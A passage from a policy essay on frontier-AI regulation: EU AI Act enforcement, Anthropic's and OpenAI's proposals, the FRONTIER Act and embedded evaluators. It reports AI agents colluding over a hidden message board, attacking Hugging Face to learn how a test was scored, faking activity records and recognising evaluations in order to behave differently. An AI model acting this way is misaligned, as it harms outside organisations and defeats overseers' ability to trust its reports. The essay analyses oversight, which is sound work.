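The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. From August 2, 2026, it could investigate developers, order corrections and impose fines, according to Joana Soares in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). EUbusiness notes that one grace period remains, which gives developers of models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

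The Commission normally starts by asking the company for information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, under *Article 92* (European Commission). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand every level of access that the company's own employees have, including access to the source code and the model's weights. They can also make the company switch off logging of the testers' activity, so that it can't study the tests and train the model to pass them.

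The Commission chooses these experts, and it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but can't choose the replacement. This removes the conflict of interest that Illinois left in place, though only for models that the Commission decides to examine.

If an evaluation reveals a serious danger, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model if necessary. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

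The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the €15 million limit applies, which is 7.5% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. The Commission can always impose a lower fine.

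### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies received some of the August requests.

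OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three organizations during tests made the inquiry more pointed. On September 11, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself.

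Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a mid-October Euronews report that the office had questioned the two companies about these incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office sent both companies further questions on November 6. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that these asked how many incidents there had been, which ones happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing. If so, requiring companies to report incidents won't be enough unless they must also monitor their agents closely.

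The replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of early December 2026, it hasn't announced formal proceedings, a fine or a restriction on any model under these rules.

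Any such case will face a legal difficulty because the incidents happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Under a strict reading, Article 55 would not cover an unreleased model even while it was attacking another company. But Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if the duty began only at release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is easier to make if the model was already on sale in Europe when the company ran the test. If the companies win on this point, the Act will have a large gap, since an AI agent can do serious damage before its developer releases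 it.

### The burden on Europe

Critics say that these rules raise costs for European companies and delay Europeans' access to new products. There is some evidence of delays. In 2024 Meta withheld a model from the EU and Apple postponed AI features there, though mainly over privacy and competition law. The costs of complying with the model rules fall mostly on a few large American companies, but Mistral, which has far less revenue, bears them too.

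The critics' best evidence is the Omnibus, which EU lawmakers adopted in July 2026. In it, the lawmakers conceded that the burden of compliance was "heavier than expected" and postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Most of those rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027.

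The reply is that the delays concern particular uses of AI, not the duties of frontier developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* made this point while the Omnibus was still under negotiation, and the final law supports it. Lawmakers did not change the model duties or the August 2026 enforcement date, and they gave the AI Office more authority over products that companies build on their own models. They blamed the delay to the high-risk rules largely on late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Model developers don't have official standards yet either, but they have the Code and answer only to the Commission.

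So the Omnibus is poor evidence that the model rules themselves cost too much. But it does show that the EU will postpone parts of the Act under pressure, and more pressure is likely. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and the first two candidates for a formal investigation are American. The AI Office may also be too small. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

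## Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing before release

European officials can order a dangerous model off the market, but no American law gives any agency a comparable power over frontier models. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked Congress to create such a power and to require testing by qualified outsiders. The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) issued with the essay, gives more detail. It offers lawmakers provisions and options rather than the text of a bill, and it leaves open how the power to block models would work.

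### What the framework would require

The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations (the EU's threshold) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency would review these criteria every year and might later replace the compute threshold with one based on what a model can do.

Each covered developer would test its models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. It would publish the results with each major release, and a report on its overall level of risk every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, work with the developer's most capable models, question its staff and publish a review stating any disagreement with the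 developer's conclusions.

Developers would have to protect their models' weights against outside thieves and their own employees, hire people to attack those defenses, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in Illinois and New York. Loss of control would count as a critical safety incident only if it caused death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face a month after the proposal would probably not have qualified.

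The agency could act if a developer had not published the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, was too close to the company, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in place. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company had corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

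Anthropic's proposal is milder than Amodei's essay suggests. Amodei compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an airliner before it carries passengers. Under Anthropic's framework, the developer tests a new model before release, but the outside evaluator works on a regular schedule and doesn't have to finish before the release.

### Why Amodei first asked only for disclosure

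The Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei cites, is named after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Leaded gasoline is a good example. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s. When governments finally acted on the damage it did to children's brains, they had to change refineries and engines all over the world, and the last country stopped selling leaded gasoline for cars only in 2021.

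Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could not tell what form AI's dangers would take or how best to test for them. Disclosure requirements suited that uncertainty because they imposed little burden, a legislature could easily change them, and they would produce some of the evidence that regulators lacked.

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described the same problem in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He wrote that premature rules could obstruct progress, while making rules too slowly could mean tolerating high risks. He suggested that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and revise them often, and that policymakers encourage this.

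In June 2025 Amodei asked for a federal disclosure standard because companies might have less reason to keep disclosing information voluntarily as their models grew more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

Amodei says that Claude Mythos Preview changed the situation. The model's skill at attacking software is good evidence for mandatory cybersecurity tests, since testers now know what ability to look for. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the list. By Amodei's earlier reasoning, a detailed law on loss of control could still be premature, because nobody has seen the worst cases and it is unclear which tests would work best.

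Anthropic expects the list of risks and requirements to change. This helps with the Collingridge dilemma but raises the problem of who should be able to change the list. It may soon be out of date if only Congress can change it, but letting an agency do so would give officials some of the discretion that the framework elsewhere tries to limit.

### One model goes through the process

If a company with $2 billion in annual AI revenue trained a model using 4 × 10²⁵ operations, Anthropic's framework would cover the model, but the Illinois law would not because the model is too small.

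The company's staff first test a version of the model that has no safety training. It finds flaws in old software but rarely turns one into a working attack. It does better in biology, where it helps volunteers without a science degree solve problems they had failed to solve before. The company therefore trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter that checks its answers. After more tests, the managers judge the remaining risk low. They release the model in May and publish the results.

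The outside evaluator reviews the company's next risk report in July. Her team finds that a determined user can get past the filter in an afternoon, and she calls the biological risk significant in her published review, which gives the agency grounds to act. If Congress has chosen the most cautious of Anthropic's options, the agency must go to court, so in August it asks a judge to restrict the model's biology answers to approved laboratories and to forbid new releases until the company has repaired the filter. In an emergency, the agency could first impose temporary limits, which would lapse unless a court upheld them.

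By August the public has been using the model for three months. Congress could avoid this by forbidding release until the evaluator reports, but every release would then have to wait for one of the few organizations that can do the evaluation.

The result would also be different if the evaluator had missed the flaw. Under another of Anthropic's options, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk. It could object to the evaluator's qualifications or access, but if both were adequate and the developer's report was reassuring, it would have no grounds to intervene.

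### How far a model resembles an aircraft

The comparison with aircraft is a good argument for having a regulator. Aircraft makers, like AI developers, know their products better than anyone else does, and a crash can kill people on the ground as well as passengers.

Aviation also shows how approval can fail. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. Boeing did not tell the agency's key officials how much power it had given flight-control software on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the plane in the United States for 20 months. Inspectors who depend on a company's account of its own product can miss critical facts about it, and an AI evaluator who spends a few weeks with a model would face a similar risk.

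The comparison is weaker on measurement, because nobody can say what safety margin would be the equivalent of a wing's for a model's knowledge of virology. An aircraft designer must show that a failure that would destroy the plane is extremely improbable, in practice about one chance in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers can calculate this because they understand the materials and have decades of accident records. The rules also required the wings of the Boeing 777 to withstand 150% of the greatest load expected in service, and when Boeing bent them until they broke in 1995, they failed at 154%.

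Frontier developers also release new models every few months, while certifying a new airliner usually takes five years or more. An approved aircraft keeps its design unless the manufacturer applies to change it, but a developer may adjust a model every few weeks, and customers can connect the model to tools that were not part of its evaluation.

The most serious difference between AI models and aircraft is that a model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, while an aircraft in a hangar endangers almost no one. A check at release would have come too late, and by November Amodei was proposing controls on training and internal use.

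He doesn't expect the aircraft comparison to last. He writes that the most powerful systems may soon look more like weaponizable nuclear material and need stricter rules than those he proposed in June.

### What a test can establish

Failing to get a forbidden answer from a model proves little, even if the tester does everything right. Suppose a tester tries 300 times to get forbidden biological advice from a model and fails every time. If the true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1%. A rate just under that would still give an attacker nearly 100 answers in 10,000 attempts. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million failures in a row.

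The calculation also relies on the unsafe assumptions that real attackers try the same things as the tester and that the model behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. A language model can learn to tell a test from ordinary use even if nobody intends it to, because tests have recognizable features, such as tidy fictional companies and suspiciously convenient opportunities to misbehave.

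In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. The models in the study are more than a year old.

There is some evidence that models can behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, examine a model's internal activity and compare test results with its behavior after release, but none of these methods is yet reliable enough to establish whether a model behaves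 differently when it suspects a test.

In *AI doesn't need regulator, it needs referee*, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, argues that testing has limited value and traditional regulation won't contain the risks, because nobody can fully explain or predict what a neural network will do. He is right about the limits of testing, but a bad result is still a strong reason to hold a model back, even though a good result is only a weak reason to call it safe. Anthropic's framework is consistent with this, since complying with the law would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

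Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had entered outside companies' systems. To find out whether a model can break into a network, a tester has to let it try, and if the test isn't properly isolated, the model may reach a real network. Virologists have long had a similar problem. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease reached English farms, probably through leaking drains, from a site where scientists studied the virus and a company made vaccine against it.

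These incidents are a reason to regulate how companies test, rather than to test less, because the companies were already running such tests though no law required them. But a law that requires more organizations to run more of these dangerous tests should also set standards for isolating them. Anthropic's June framework requires evaluators to guard their access to a model against theft and misuse, but has no specific rule on preventing a model from reaching other people's computers during a test.

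### The five principles of November

On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for federal legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

1. Developers must assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents publicly.
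2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test and audit the models. The authorities could stop training and internal use as well as release.
3. Independent evaluators must have access to the company much like that of its employees.
4. After developing a much more capable model, a company must wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait.
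5. A model that reaches a given level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities could halt its training or deployment.

These go well beyond the June proposal. The agency could intervene while a model was still inside the company, and the final principle would make further progress conditional on safety.

The waiting period is the newest idea. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the chain reaction under control. If a company takes 120 days to build each model with the previous one's help, a 75-day wait lengthens the cycle to 195 days, an increase of about 60%. If automation later cuts the building time to 15 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle to 90 days, six times as long. The rule therefore slows development only modestly while people do most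 of the research, but greatly once AI does most of it, which is when people most need time to study each new model.

The company could still use its older models for research during the wait, so progress would not stop. It might also argue that a new model was not "much more capable" than the last one, or describe capability research as safety research. Inspectors would need to see which models its engineers used every day, which is one reason Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

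The obvious objection is competition from China. Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so a two- or three-month wait with each generation could use up much of that lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the US government has other ways to slow China.

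Mowshowitz is more doubtful that the other rules would constrain developers. The major developers already test their models and publish risk reports, and he thinks a company could write a report that satisfies the law but reveals little. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety document to comply with California's law and keeps another as its real policy. Requiring a report does little good unless someone outside the company has the authority to reject it.

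Some of Amodei's critics want a ban. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) covers the social media reaction to his essay from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had already introduced a bill in September to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei argues in the essay that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes that developers can build it safely. Much of his argument depends on that last belief, which no existing test could confirm.

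### OpenAI, the White House and Congress

OpenAI has also moved toward binding rules, and published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's in June. The main difference, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal can't block a release. The institute adds that policymakers would still have to create most of what the plan needs, including threshold definitions and organizations to do the assessments.

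In September, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. It has also tried to limit differences between state rules. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI objected to the AI provisions in a Massachusetts bill, suggested annual audits on the Illinois model instead and warned against "fragmented oversight". A single national standard would make compliance cheaper for OpenAI whether or not it made models safer.

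President Trump issued the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on June 2, 2026, according to Coin Insider. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step toward a greater role for government, but thought it should go further and make testing mandatory.

The bill in Congress closest to Anthropic's proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on July 23. It would require large developers to hire auditors every year, much as Illinois does. The very largest would also need continuing assessment by an organization licensed by the Commerce Department. That organization would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, which Illinois doesn't require its auditors to do.

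| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies that need an outside safety assessment | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
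| Outside assessor | Independent evaluator; licensing is optional | Licensed verification organization |
| Frequency | "Regularly"; the company's risk reports are due every six months | At least every six months |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Grounds for stopping a model | One of the listed violations | Imminent catastrophic risk |

Neither plan would require every model to get official approval before release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation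 per day. This power applies to models before release, whereas Anthropic's June framework mostly did not. However, the Secretary may find it hard to show that a catastrophe is imminent when a model has not yet harmed anyone.

Under the bill, precautions count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor might therefore have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic, with no reliable figure for either. The Commerce Department could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so it could not extend the rules to smaller models that turned out to be dangerous.

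Industry groups object to the audits. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice said the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill lets companies set reasonable security conditions for assessors, but any limit on what an assessor can see must appear in the assessor's report.

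As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, but that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a separate bill under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead a process for testing and verifying models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

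### The charge of regulatory capture

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), by a conservative columnist at Hot Air, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. It argues that Anthropic, its investors and its founders' friends and relatives control the organizations that would do the auditing, so a law requiring outside auditors would put Anthropic's associates in charge of its rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, shares Frazier's worry that such rules favor established firms. According to Freedom Bunker, he adds that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators honest.

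The auditing charge has some basis, because AI safety is a small field in which many people have worked together, funded one another or moved between nonprofits and companies. But "control" is too strong a word, especially if a federal agency does the testing, which Anthropic describes as the ideal. Its framework would also bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer or major personal conflicts. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them to companies at random, much as the Gujarat auditors were. These last two measures are only suggestions, though, and a critic could reasonably ask Anthropic to support a bill that makes them compulsory.

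Le Pogam's complaint about regulators overlooks the June framework, which proposes court approval, equal treatment of comparable models and quick appeals to protect against abuse. But these protections would also make the agency rely more on what the company and its evaluator tell it, because it couldn't act on its own assessment.

Other parts of the proposal are hard to explain as an attempt at capture. A company that wanted a comfortable law would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and protect compliant firms from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both in the November essay. The waiting period would also burden the leading companies most, including Anthropic, though none of this proves Amodei's motives.

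### Open-weight models

During the 2024 debate over California's SB 1047, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would harm open development because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to shut down. The legislature responded with a narrow change, limiting the shutdown duty to models still under the developer's control.

An open-weight model might fail mandatory testing even if a closed model with the same knowledge of virology passes, because Anthropic's framework judges a model as the company deploys it, with its safeguards working. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter the answers and close the accounts of suspicious users. Once a company has published the weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the refusals and run the model without a filter.

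Developers of open-weight models can fairly say that this favors companies like Anthropic, which sells access and keeps its weights secret. Supporters can reply that releasing weights and selling access carry different risks, and that no agency can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The size thresholds would also exempt most universities and small firms. This defense is fairly strong for models with a proven dangerous ability, but weak if evaluators fail an open model only because they can't measure its risk.

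An American agency also could not stop a Chinese company from publishing a similarly capable model, so blocking an American model would only provide time until a foreign equivalent appeared. Anthropic would use that time to prepare for attacks "wherever the capability originates". Half of its framework concerns defenses, such as disease surveillance and hardened infrastructure, that would help against attacks involving any model.

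## Amodei's plan for evaluators inside the companies and a slower pace

Congress has not passed any of these bills, so the frontier companies still decide how fast to move and how much outsiders may see. In September, Amodei (2026) asked them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow down and let outside evaluators watch. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

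The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. Each frontier company would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. The United States and other democracies would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, though compliance would be hard to check. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators immediately and asked governments to require them at other companies. In the November sequel, Amodei says the United States should seek cooperation with China on safety without relaxing its export controls.

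### Why slow down now

The first of Amodei's two reasons is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Claude writes over 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei doesn't think today's models could build a successor without people, but he thinks models may soon be able to and could then improve faster than anyone could learn to control them.

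His other reason is the attack on Hugging Face in July, which hurt nobody and did little damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The timing is a guess, but agents have already behaved this badly, and he points out that other companies, including his own, have had milder incidents.

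Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when some researchers first called for a pause. Models then could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying those dangers in them would have been like learning human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he believes an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk. This explains why he changed his mind, but it provides no way to decide when to speed up again, because next year's models will be both more dangerous and more useful to study.

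### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest outside account of the attack is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

To measure how well its models could break into software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and told each to break into a program using one particular flaw. It intended each agent to work alone in a closed environment. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the assigned flaw, so many agents had an impossible task. Some looked for a way to cheat and discovered they could leave one another messages in a system OpenAI provided for installing software.

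About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there over five days. They divided the work, and some ruined their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how OpenAI's software scored the test. They recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. At least one agent refused.

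The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. They didn't submit those answers because they believed the scoring software would check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

### What the investigators could check

Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI, which had originally agreed to two. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and used a broader search, which brought the total to about 1,300. The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators also had the contents of the message board and interviewed nine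 OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

This was enough to reconstruct most of what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. The investigators estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

The investigators couldn't explain why the agents behaved this way. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had shut down after the incident, so they couldn't run it. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the company's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would help. It also excluded events after July 13, although agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems for several more days.

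The investigators couldn't read everything because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the attackers. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. The attackers had also faked records of what an agent had done in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but better ones would have been harder to find.

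OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. For example, it allowed only thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning and withheld some details of how the main model was trained. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admit that they knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and editing it, though they stand by their findings.

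An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, can demand evidence from an airline and publish its own conclusions. METR wants independent researchers to be able to trace misbehavior to particular training runs and judge whether a company's fixes would work. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), but METR had not seen them beforehand and had no mandate to verify them.

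### What an embedded evaluator can see

An evaluator who tested only finished models would probably have missed this, because OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the company's models had been improvising unauthorized message boards since at least May. An outside evaluator working among them might have heard about it two months before the attack and asked what the company was doing about it. She might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own staff knew about the message boards and it still happened, but someone outside the company would have known.

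An embedded evaluator can also study how a model came to behave as it does. If a model is rewarded in training for passing a software test and learns to pass by altering the test, the behavior may not appear in the finished model when there are signs that it is being watched. But the training records would show the behavior developing. The evaluator can also see which models staff use every day, what managers decided after a bad result, and whether the software that monitors the company's agents works. METR tested that software at Anthropic in March 2026 and, with Redwood, at OpenAI in October. Each test took three weeks and exposed new weaknesses.

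*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and his colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit can support. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system. At the highest, auditors continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The six days at OpenAI were much closer to the lowest level. Embedding evaluators in a company makes the checking continuous, but that alone doesn't stop the company from deceiving them.

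Outside reviewers have had to rely heavily on a company's good faith. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its report, including an unredacted one. The reviewers still had to assume that many of the company's answers were honest, and they thought their methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review. An evaluator with her own login can check some of those answers.

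### METR's terms at Anthropic

In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models are off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

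The ban on seeing the models' design could matter because much of what evaluators now know about a model's intentions comes from the reasoning it writes down. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, an evaluator would want to know before the company finished training it.

METR is the only evaluator so far with the fullest access. Anthropic is developing three levels:

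| Level | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None named | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | METR | Much like that of an employee | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture, and in October it was in talks with Hugging Face.

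Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can remove narrow categories of information. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing text. These terms are better than the ones Anthropic first sought. Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI, which promised days later to match his commitment, also endorsed "editorial independence". But as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

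Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its negotiations, and that it reserves approval rights only when it hasn't worked with an evaluator before. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access and protection for evaluators against retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

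The companies have secrets worth protecting, and an evaluator who knows how a leading model works would be valuable to a rival or a foreign spy. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Precautions under discussion include having company staff observe the evaluators and forbidding evaluators to work at two companies at once. Having staff present would make it harder for an employee to speak frankly about a manager, so METR has asked for private interviews.

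### Who controls the evaluators

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some large banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) finds the comparison misleading, because banks admit supervisors only when the law makes them. He expects voluntary monitors to end up like Enron's auditor. He also asks who would pay them, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He writes that an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job at the company.

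The concern about payment is fairly well addressed. METR doesn't accept money from companies for these assessments, and it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August. Evaluators must not own shares in Anthropic or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. They could still be tempted by the prospect of a future job with the company. California plans to restrict such jobs for auditors under AB 1405, but not until 2029.

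Karpf's point about the law is harder to answer. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who wrote that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Anthropic has since given METR better terms, but no law obliges the company to keep METR, whereas a bank would break the law by sending its supervisors home. METR also can't stop a training run or a release. If Anthropic sent the six evaluators home, they could say so publicly, and the prospect of that embarrassment might deter the company.

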